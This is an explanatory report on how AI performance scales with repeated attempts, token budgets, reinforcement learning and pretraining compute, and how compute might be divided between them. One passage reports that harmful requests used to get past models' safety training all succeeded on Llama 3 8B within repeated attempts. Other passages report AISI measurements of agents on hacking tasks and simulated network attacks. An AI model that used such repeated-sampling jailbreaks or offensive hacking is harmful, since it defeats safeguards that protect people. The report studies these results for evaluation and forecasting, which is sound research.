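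The table shows two invented benchmarks. In one, half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.001. The other has five equal groups, with p = 0.5, 0.05, 0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005.

| Attempts, k | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups: problems solved (%) | 25 | 50 | 55 | 82 | 100 |
| Five groups: problems solved (%) | 11 | 29 | 49 | 69 | 88 |

With two groups, the score rises in two steps. By ten attempts the model has solved the easy half, and the score then barely rises until the model has made enough attempts to start solving the hard half. With five groups the steps overlap, and the score rises almost log-linearly, by 18 to 20 points for each tenfold increase in attempts. No single problem follows this curve, but the overall score does because each tenfold step in difficulty contains the same number of problems. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*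 (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same shape from a more elaborate model, which treats reasoning as a partly random search through a network of skills.

Brown and colleagues measured such curves on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks models to fix real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000.

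They fitted the share of problems solved, c, with

−log(c) = a·k^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants. (They write the same law with the signs reversed.) The fit was good for most models and tasks but less exact than the laws for pretraining loss, and one model's results on formal proofs clearly departed from it. Models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. If one model needs ten times as many attempts to go from 20% to 40%, a larger relative should need about ten times as many too. This might allow a developer to forecast a new model's whole curve from a few attempts per problem, although Brown and colleagues established the similarity only by overlaying the curves.

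### Where the power law comes from

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how exponential progress on each problem adds up to a power law for the benchmark. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k. The curve at large k therefore depends on how many very hard problems the benchmark contains. If the density of problems near p = 0 is approximately C·p^(b−1), the unsolved share after many attempts is approximately

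C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once b is fixed. With b = 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild assumptions: a power law in k can arise only if the density has this form near zero.

They checked the explanation on 128 competition mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that researchers had used to try to get past models' safety training. Most models had the predicted spread of difficulty. Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception, because every harmful request succeeded within the allowed attempts. With no very hard cases to slow the increase, the success rate of these requests rose faster than a power law.

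This lets researchers forecast with less compute. They usually have a model make many attempts, plot pass@k and extend the line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of p and calculate the curve from it. In simulations where the true exponent was known, their method reduced the error in the exponent about tenfold, or matched the usual method's accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less compute.

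The difficulty is with problems the model hasn't solved yet, because after 100 failures it's hard to tell whether a problem has p = 0.005 or p = 0.00005. The method chooses a distribution that puts the right share of problems in this unmeasured range, so it assumes a shape for the part of the curve that the forecast most depends on. If some problems are effectively impossible for the model, the real curve will flatten where the forecast keeps rising. In Brown's tests, for example, all eight Pythia models failed every competitive programming problem even with 10,000 attempts.

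The number of attempts also affects forecasts of the gains from pretraining. In a separate study of the Pythia models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the exponent relating pass rates to pretraining compute rose from about 0.12 to 0.38 as the number of attempts grew. A developer who plans to use many attempts should therefore expect a different gain from pretraining than one who plans to use one.

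### Picking out the right answer

To benefit from repeated attempts, a user needs a way to identify a correct one. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs. Most questions have no comparable check, so developers use substitutes, and with these the results stop improving after far fewer attempts.

Majority voting picks the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A second model, called a reward model, can instead score each answer. Brown and colleagues tried both methods with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. With the selection method that improved most, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

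OpenAI's results for o1 also show that the gain from more attempts depends heavily on how the answer is selected. Voting over 64 attempts raised its AIME score from 74% to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, voting added less than a point. OpenAI also entered a version of o1 tuned for programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when OpenAI selected which programs to submit and would have averaged 156 with random selection. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. OpenAI didn't need to select programs in that case because the contest's grader checked them.

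An imperfect checker sets a limit that more attempts can't remove. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, and the developer uses the first answer that passes. With enough attempts, the chance that this answer is right approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)·f).

With f = 1%, this is 99% for a problem with p = 0.5 but only 9% for one with p = 0.001. In the two-group benchmark above, the score would level off at about 54%, even though pass@k approaches 100%. The hard problems need the most attempts, so they give the checker the most chances to accept a wrong answer.

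Real checkers sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. In the competitive programming set, the tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35 of the 122 problems they examined. Where no checker exists, one that could follow a model's reasoning might help identify right answers. When the team read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to right answers on grade-school problems, over 90% were sound, even on problems the model rarely solved.

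### Parallel agents

Agents that work separately on the same task amount to repeated attempts, so the same formula applies. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce compute. Meta compared Muse Spark's parallel agents with a single agent at a similar waiting time, so the parallel agents probably used more compute.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared, at equal compute, one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. The table gives average scores for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

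| Benchmark | One long attempt (%) | Ten short attempts (%) | Total tokens needed before ten do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1 | 78.4 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |

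Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps a lot on questions a model can answer in one go. On long tasks, each agent needs millions of tokens to make progress, so ten agents do better than one only when the total budget is very large. Newer models also gain less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although that test had only twelve problems.

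Restarting can still help when a single attempt gets stuck. The blogger joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* that a single attempt typically levels off over time, while running more independent attempts keeps adding successes. The whole system therefore may not have reached its limit when one agent's performance levels off.

The performance of cooperating agents is harder to forecast because they can divide a task too large for any one of them or pass their mistakes to each other, and the pass@k formula accounts for neither. McFadyen and colleagues tested only independent attempts, so their results don't show how a coordinated team would improve as it grows.

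### Do agents' scores level off?

For long tasks, evaluators now usually limit the total number of tokens an agent reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that success on a private set of hacking tasks rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token limit. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10.

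McFadyen and colleagues extended this to other fields, comparing the budgets that evaluators usually allow with much larger ones. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which puts the benchmarks on the same scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
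| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The paper describes both software benchmarks as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. For TerminalBench, this is mainly because the largest budget was only 1.4 times the usual one. TerminalBench's gain per tenfold increase is closer to FrontierMath's than to SWE-Bench Pro's, but the estimate is rough because the range is so narrow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks. This figure seems different because it is measured from 1 million tokens, well below the upper end of the usual range.

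McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as levelled off if, at the largest budget, it rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in compute. By this standard, every model was still improving on TerminalBench and the hacking tasks, but all had levelled off on HealthBench. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. The standard is generous, since a curve that gains two points from ten times the compute still counts as rising.

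Results on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, seem to conflict. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that seven models improved log-linearly with more tokens, without a plateau, with gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models levelled off within 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while the much stronger Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. In another test, AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A log-linear trend across several models can therefore fail for the next model if that model reaches a step it can't do.

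The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period. AISI, however, expects further gains beyond 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, especially for recent models. A general answer depends on which tasks and budgets it covers. For current agents on long tasks with clear feedback, many performance curves are still rising at the largest budgets tested.

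### Longer tasks need more tokens

Part of this improvement comes from giving agents enough tokens to finish a job, since an agent that runs out halfway fails however capable it is. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* argues for separating this effect from cases where extra compute makes the model better at a task.

AISI's data suggest that the effect is large. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task with the time a skilled person would need. The two rose together, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. On MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer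 weeks.

Agents with small token budgets are therefore most likely to run out before finishing the longest tasks. AISI estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. As an example of diminishing returns, *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* suggests that eight times the compute might double the horizon. At that rate, AISI's twentyfold increase would have multiplied the horizon by about 2.7, but the horizon grew about sevenfold. The larger gain makes sense if many of the failures at 2.5 million tokens occurred because the agents ran out of tokens before finishing.

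Developers who know roughly how long a job takes a person can use this trend to estimate the minimum token budget to within about an order of magnitude. But the scatter around the trend is wide, and AISI has tested the trend only in software and hacking. Forecasting the score at that budget is harder, and AISI lists estimating high-budget performance from runs with smaller budgets as an open question.

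Cost is another limit. AISI and the security company Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this figure starts high because a tiny budget produces hardly any successes, then falls, and eventually rises again as agents spend tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is often better for everyday use than the one with the highest score. METR has proposed comparing agents with people through an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on either brings the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes the agents' early results in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model as underwhelming.

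### How the test setup moves the curve

Two evaluators can give the same model the same number of tokens and get different curves. McFadyen's tests let agents resubmit answers, either with feedback on whether each answer was right or with only confirmation that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the lower figure overstates the gain, because the team gave credit if any submission was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered most scores, especially on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

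The experimental setup can also create a plateau. The software ended an attempt after three similar submissions in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench, while only a few ran out of tokens. A larger token budget could hardly have helped the stopped agents. A different prompt, or a way of pushing the agent towards new approaches, might have kept the curve rising.

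ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A forecast that was exactly right for the standard setup would have been about 30 points too low for the adapted one. The two scores alone don't show whether the adapted setup used more compute or made better use of the same amount. To find out, an evaluator would need to run both setups at several matching compute budgets.

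## How should compute be divided between pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning?

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to compare how much compute it takes to gain another point of accuracy through pretraining, through RL and through longer reasoning. Separate scaling curves don't allow this comparison, because researchers fit each curve with the other two inputs held fixed. The published estimates mostly compare two inputs at a time, and they are based on small models or a few launch charts. They support fairly well the conclusion that a heavily used model should be smaller, and trained on more text, than would be best if only training compute mattered. It is far less certain how much compute should go to RL.

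### The cost of a model over its lifetime

Pretraining takes about 6ND operations for N parameters and D tokens, and using the finished model takes about 2N per token. The lifetime total is therefore roughly

total compute = 6ND + C_RL + 2NT,

where C_RL is the compute for RL and T is the number of tokens the model processes in use. T is the number of queries, times the attempts per query, times the tokens per attempt.

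Hoffmann's recommended split gives the lowest loss for a given 6ND but ignores the last term. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana et al., 2023) adds expected use to the calculation. The invented example below does the same for three models that all reach a loss of 1.91 nats according to Hoffmann's published constants. Compute is in units of 10^24 FLOP and excludes RL.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Total after 1 trillion tokens of use | After 10 trillion | After 100 trillion |
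|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 4.0 trillion | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.76 | 8.96 |
| 20 billion | 9.7 trillion | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 5.17 |
| 10 billion | 48 trillion | 2.85 | 2.87 | 3.05 | 4.85 |

The 20-billion-parameter model takes 22% more compute to train than the 40-billion one but half as much per token of use, so it uses less compute in total after 5.2 trillion tokens. That is 5.2 billion queries at 1,000 tokens per answer, or 520 million at 10,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, so developers who expect long reasoning should switch to a smaller model at lower query volumes. The 10-billion model uses less compute in total than the 20-billion one after about 84 trillion tokens.

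But by the same formula, a model with fewer than 3.9 billion parameters can't reach a loss of 1.91, however much text it is trained on. The 10-billion-parameter model already needs nearly 4,800 tokens per parameter, far more than the training runs used to fit the formula, and much of that text would probably have to be repeated. Two models with the same loss may also perform differently on real tasks.

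A large RL run strengthens the case for a smaller model, because much of the run's compute goes into generating answers, as it did in Khatri and colleagues' runs.

### Planning for repeated attempts

Early work on trading model size against reasoning treated the trained models as fixed. Snell and colleagues argued in 2024 that extra compute at answer time, if allocated well, can help more than using a larger model. That result helps a developer choose which existing model to run, but not which one to train.

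Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, treat the training decision and the number of attempts k as one problem. They set two limits, one on training compute (6ND) and one on the compute for each token served (2Nk). Under the second limit, a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. They then add a term to Hoffmann's formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

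L is now the average of −log(pass@k) over the problems in a task, and G and γ describe how quickly extra attempts help. With both limits fixed, increasing N reduces D and k together. The best size therefore satisfies

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β + γ·G/k^γ.

The condition for training alone lacks the last term. Adding it increases the compute counted for a larger model, so the best N is smaller and the model trains on more text. A second version of the law predicts pass@k directly, using a fitted distribution of problem difficulty, and leads to even smaller models.

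The team fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, including 21 that they trained for much longer than usual. The table gives pass@k for the best of these long-trained models and for the best model with a conventional split. All used 2.56×10^19 FLOP of training compute and had a limit of 2×10^9 FLOP per token served.

| Task | Long-trained model (parameters) | Conventional model (parameters) |
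|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge recall | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| SciQ: science questions | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy: science questions | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

The 37-million-parameter model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and got 27 attempts, while the 901-million-parameter model got one. The long-trained models also won on the other three tasks. Fine-tuning made the recommended models somewhat less extreme but didn't reverse the result.

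When Roberts and colleagues fitted the laws only to the conventional models, predictions for the long-trained models were typically off by 2.8% with the loss version and 8.4% with the accuracy version. This tests extrapolation to more tokens per parameter, not to more compute. They also extrapolated their recommendations to 10^25 FLOP, about 390,000 times the compute of their largest runs, and no test supports the exact ratios at that scale.

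The method also measures pass@k, so it assumes that the user can pick out a right answer. Because the scaling law limits training and use separately, a developer can't work out from it how to divide money between them without also forecasting how much people will use the model.

### When memory costs more than arithmetic

Counting 2N operations per token gives a good estimate of the cost of short answers. For long ones, much of the cost comes from fetching data from memory. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache, and fetches the whole cache each time it writes a new token. In a lecture for Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope explains that serving many users in one batch lets them share a single fetch of the model's parameters. Without batching, the cost per user can be a thousand times higher. But users can't share their KV caches, so batching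 doesn't reduce the cost of fetching them.

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, include this in the price of an answer. For one attempt of L tokens with a short prompt, their formula is approximately

cost = 2NL + (r + I)·S·L².

S is the cache size per token, r depends on how the model shares cached data between attention heads, and I is the number of operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to fetch one unit of memory. The second term grows with the square of the answer's length. In the models examined, this term was 10 to 1,000 times as large as the first once answers passed about 4,000 tokens.

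The second term is large for small models because their caches are large relative to their size. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, nearly three times the memory of the model itself, while Qwen3-32B needs only 8 GB. In this family, doubling the number of parameters increases the cache by only 18%. If a developer counts only operations, a 14-billion-parameter model writing 8,000 tokens costs about as much as a 4-billion-parameter model writing 24,000. With memory included, the same money buys only about 9,000 tokens from the smaller model, which is rarely enough to make up for its lower ability.

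One study compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the AIME mathematics competition. Up to about 14 billion parameters, using a larger model was a better use of resources than longer reasoning or more attempts. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models benefited from reasoning for more than 10,000 tokens. Choosing models this way reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. In another model family, the threshold was about 7 billion parameters.

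Changing the architecture can also move the threshold. With sparse attention, each new token uses only selected parts of the cache, so resource use again grows roughly in proportion to length. Small models then become competitive over a wider range of budgets. In one test of a practical version of this method, ordinary attention needed 8.6 times the resources to reach the same accuracy.

These results seem to contradict the advice from Roberts and colleagues to train small models and sample them often. But Roberts and colleagues used models with under a billion parameters that gave very short answers, for which memory matters much less. The memory needed for long reasoning weakens the case for small models. In the lifetime example above, the 20-billion model halves the cost of each token served. If the cache dominated that cost and grew with model size as it does in Qwen3, the saving would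 be only about 15%, and the model would have to serve far more tokens to offset its extra training. However, Sadhukhan and colleagues assume large data centres with big batches, and note that smaller models may still be better on a local machine. They also compare models that already exist, so their budgets don't include training.

### How much of the gain comes from RL itself?

RL makes a model better at answering and also makes longer reasoning useful. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord tried to separate these two effects. He used Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, and on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model.

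Ord plotted each model's score against the number of tokens it wrote. The reasoning model's scores at different lengths lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The gap between this line and the older model's score at the same length is the direct gain from RL. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
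|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited about half the gain to RL, based on the reasoning model's score with thinking switched off. But even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so some of the gain they credited to RL also came from longer answers.

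The percentages depend on the answer length at which one measures RL's contribution. Ord measured it at the older model's short answer length. If the older model couldn't make use of 30 times as many tokens, nearly the whole gain at the longer length would depend on RL. Because RL and longer answers work together, no single division of the credit is correct. For planning, the more useful finding is that most of the improvement required more compute for every answer.

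### The exchange rate between RL and reasoning

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates that multiplying reasoning compute by some factor improves performance as much as multiplying RL compute by the square of that factor. The estimate is based mainly on two charts OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in reasoning compute raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore gained about half as much per tenfold increase, and at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute.

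Later charts fit the estimate. Scores on OpenAI's training curve for o1 and o3 rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. o3 was trained with about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and matched its scores using about a third of the tokens.

Whether more RL is worthwhile at Ord's rate depends on how much compute RL already uses. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only 9%. If the two are equal, the same step raises the total to 5.5 times its previous level. The alternative is to triple the reasoning per answer, which adds twice the compute currently used to serve the model, while ten times the RL adds nine times the current RL compute. More RL therefore takes less additional compute as long as RL currently uses less than about two-ninths as much compute as serving the model.

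Ord also compares RL with pretraining, using older estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in reasoning compute. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as reasoning, the same gain would take a millionfold increase in RL compute, which is far out of reach once RL is as large as pretraining. This figure is very sensitive to both rough estimates. If RL needed only 1.5 times as many factors of ten as reasoning, the required increase would be about 32,000-fold.

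Even if these rates are taken at face value, RL can warrant a substantial share of compute despite its shallow curve. If all three curves are log-linear and their gains simply add up, compute is best divided in proportion to the gain each input brings per tenfold increase. In Ord's figures, those gains are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 for pretraining, reasoning and RL, so half of lifetime compute would go to pretraining, a third to reasoning and a sixth to RL. If RL were twice as effective per tenfold increase, its share would rise to about 29%. This calculation is crude, not least because a larger model uses more compute for every reasoning token. With RL at such a large share, developers could no longer multiply it by ten without much affecting total compute.

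### Objections to Ord's estimates

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do. Its main objection is that the evidence for the exchange rate is thin, because the estimate relies on slopes read from a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on the compute axis. The slope also depends on the training method. In Khatri's comparison, ScaleRL gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as an older recipe, although at much lower compute than o1 or o3. Doubling OpenAI's slope would reduce Ord's estimate from 10,000 to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of the training budget.

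Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 reached the same score that December with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. This makes high reasoning costs easier to bear, but a developer still has to pay them on each new model's hardest tasks.

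Vladimir Nesov and others disputed Ord's background claim that pretraining has stalled. They pointed out that GPT-4.5 used closer to 10 than 100 times GPT-4's compute, so its smaller-than-hoped improvement is not evidence of worse returns. Ord replied that the scaling laws may well still hold, but that developers now increase pretraining compute more slowly and get less practical value from each tenfold increase.

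Another objection is that RL raises the level of performance at which more reasoning stops helping. A developer can't expect an old model to match a new one on tasks the old model can't do at all, even with a hundred times the tokens. The exchange rate applies only where both curves are still rising. RL may also warrant more compute than such calculations assign to it, because some skills, such as operating particular software, are hard to learn from ordinary text.

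Part of the shallow slope may come from answers getting longer during training. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL run, the average length grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. Compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If scores rise log-linearly with steps, longer answers alone halve the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Controlling answer length might recover some of that loss. For this and other reasons, one reply to Ord guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute, well short of a million.

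### What developers have spent on RL

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying RL directly to its V3 base model. Khatri and colleagues put its RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining compute. This agrees with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reports using 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives about 5% for R1, based on 147,000 GPU-hours. The estimates differ mostly in scope, since the larger figure matches the total for R1-Zero's run plus 41,000 GPU-hours for R1 and 5,000 for preparing its fine-tuning data.

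A later open model used a larger share for RL. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the main pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter model took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, or about 980,000 GPU-hours. The textbook reports that the RL stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs, which is about 134,000 GPU-hours, or 14% of the pretraining figure. Both calculations compare GPU-hours, not FLOP, and GPUs may do less arithmetic per hour while generating answers.

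Frontier developers have published less. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase in RL compute from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to OpenAI's more than tenfold increase from o1 to o3. In a chart from Grok 4's launch in July 2025, RL compute appeared to have caught up with pretraining compute. Ord thought in late 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from that point. RL's known share of training compute therefore ranged from under 4% to about half within a single year, and none of these developers has shown that its split was the best.

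Compute shares based on final training runs also leave out the compute used for experiments. The textbook notes that, as of 2026, a single test run in RL research can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so one large experiment can use about as much compute as R1-Zero's entire RL run. Even choosing a learning rate for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning took four trial runs totaling about 37,000 GPU-hours.

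### Fitting the inputs together

Shen and colleagues' chess models provide the most direct evidence on how to split compute between pretraining and RL. They combined their law for RL with Hoffmann's formula for pretraining loss, then calculated the result of 400 ways to divide each compute budget. The best share for RL rose with total compute, from about 20% at the budget where the best model size was 50 million parameters to 28% where it was 680 million. The best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to Hoffmann's recommendation for the compute spent on pretraining.

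These shares are for pass@1. When the team measured pass@16, RL added little for the larger models, and extra compute was often better used on pretraining. A developer who expects users to make many attempts, and has a checker to pick out the correct ones, should therefore probably give RL a smaller share of compute than one whose users make a single attempt.

The best RL share may not keep rising at larger budgets. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified learner that goes through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL. The learner earns a reward only if every decision in a sequence is right. With six decisions, a learner that gets each one right half the time earns a reward in under 2% of attempts, while one that is right 90% of the time does so in 53%. RL therefore wastes compute until the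 earlier stages have made the learner accurate enough. In this model, the best RL share can rise over some ranges of budget and fall over others, and it is higher when the labels for supervised fine-tuning contain more errors. The model is far simpler than a language model, so its percentages don't transfer, but its results are a good reason not to extend the chess trend to frontier budgets.

RL settings can also change how much a model later gains from reasoning. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that RL with a fixed limit on answer length can improve accuracy within the limit while reducing the benefit of longer answers afterwards. A developer who trained with short answers to save compute might then conclude that long reasoning isn't worth the compute. Training with several limits might preserve both the accuracy gain and the benefit of longer answers, but nobody has yet shown that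 it does.

Treating the stages as separate may even be a mistake. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared the usual sequence with a unified method that mixes ordinary training text into the RL updates. At equal total compute, the unified method did better at small and large budgets, while at medium budgets the usual sequence was sometimes better on tasks like those in training. On tests of generalization, the unified method did better at almost every budget.

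No published study appears to have fitted pretraining, RL and reasoning jointly at scale. Roberts and colleagues left out RL, and Shen and colleagues held the reasoning budget fixed in their scaling law. Neither team trained a model larger than about a billion parameters. A developer could fit all three itself by pretraining four model sizes on three amounts of text each, running RL on all twelve models, and testing saved checkpoints from each RL run at several reasoning budgets. The checkpoints from one run would show performance at many amounts of RL, and the reasoning tests would need no further training. The RL runs would take the most compute, because they would have to be long enough to show where performance levels off.

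## How well have forecasts matched the frontier models that were built?

Developers seldom publish a forecast before training a frontier model, so few forecasts can be publicly checked against results. GPT-4 is the best-documented case. For later models, outsiders mostly have to work backwards from the losses and scores of the finished models, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic published the losses only in November and December 2026.

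### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss by using a power law with a floor and extrapolating by a factor of about 10,000. It measured the loss on code from its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. GPT-4 lies on the predicted curve in the chart in OpenAI's 2023 report, but the report doesn't state the forecast's error, so we can't compare its accuracy with that of Marin's forecast for Delphi.

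The coding forecast was narrower, leaving out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems. OpenAI charted only one difficulty group, which contains 23 problems. The forecast was very accurate for that group but less accurate for the easiest one.

The same report includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which a forecast from smaller models would have been wrong even about the direction of change. The task comes from a contest to find cases where larger models do worse. Each question describes a gamble and its outcome, such as a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, which the player happens to win. The model has to say whether taking the bet was the right decision. Taking this bet was a mistake, but the lucky result can mislead a model into saying it was right. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

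### What GPT-4.5 delivered

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased pretraining compute by another factor of ten for this model, then quietly retired it. Many people had hoped for an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but that improvement had taken far more than a tenfold increase in compute.

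The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In the scores listed with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4.5 is at 137, seven points above the last 2024 version of GPT-4o. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released ten weeks before GPT-4.5, is at 142. GPT-4.1 came out less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5 and has the same score.

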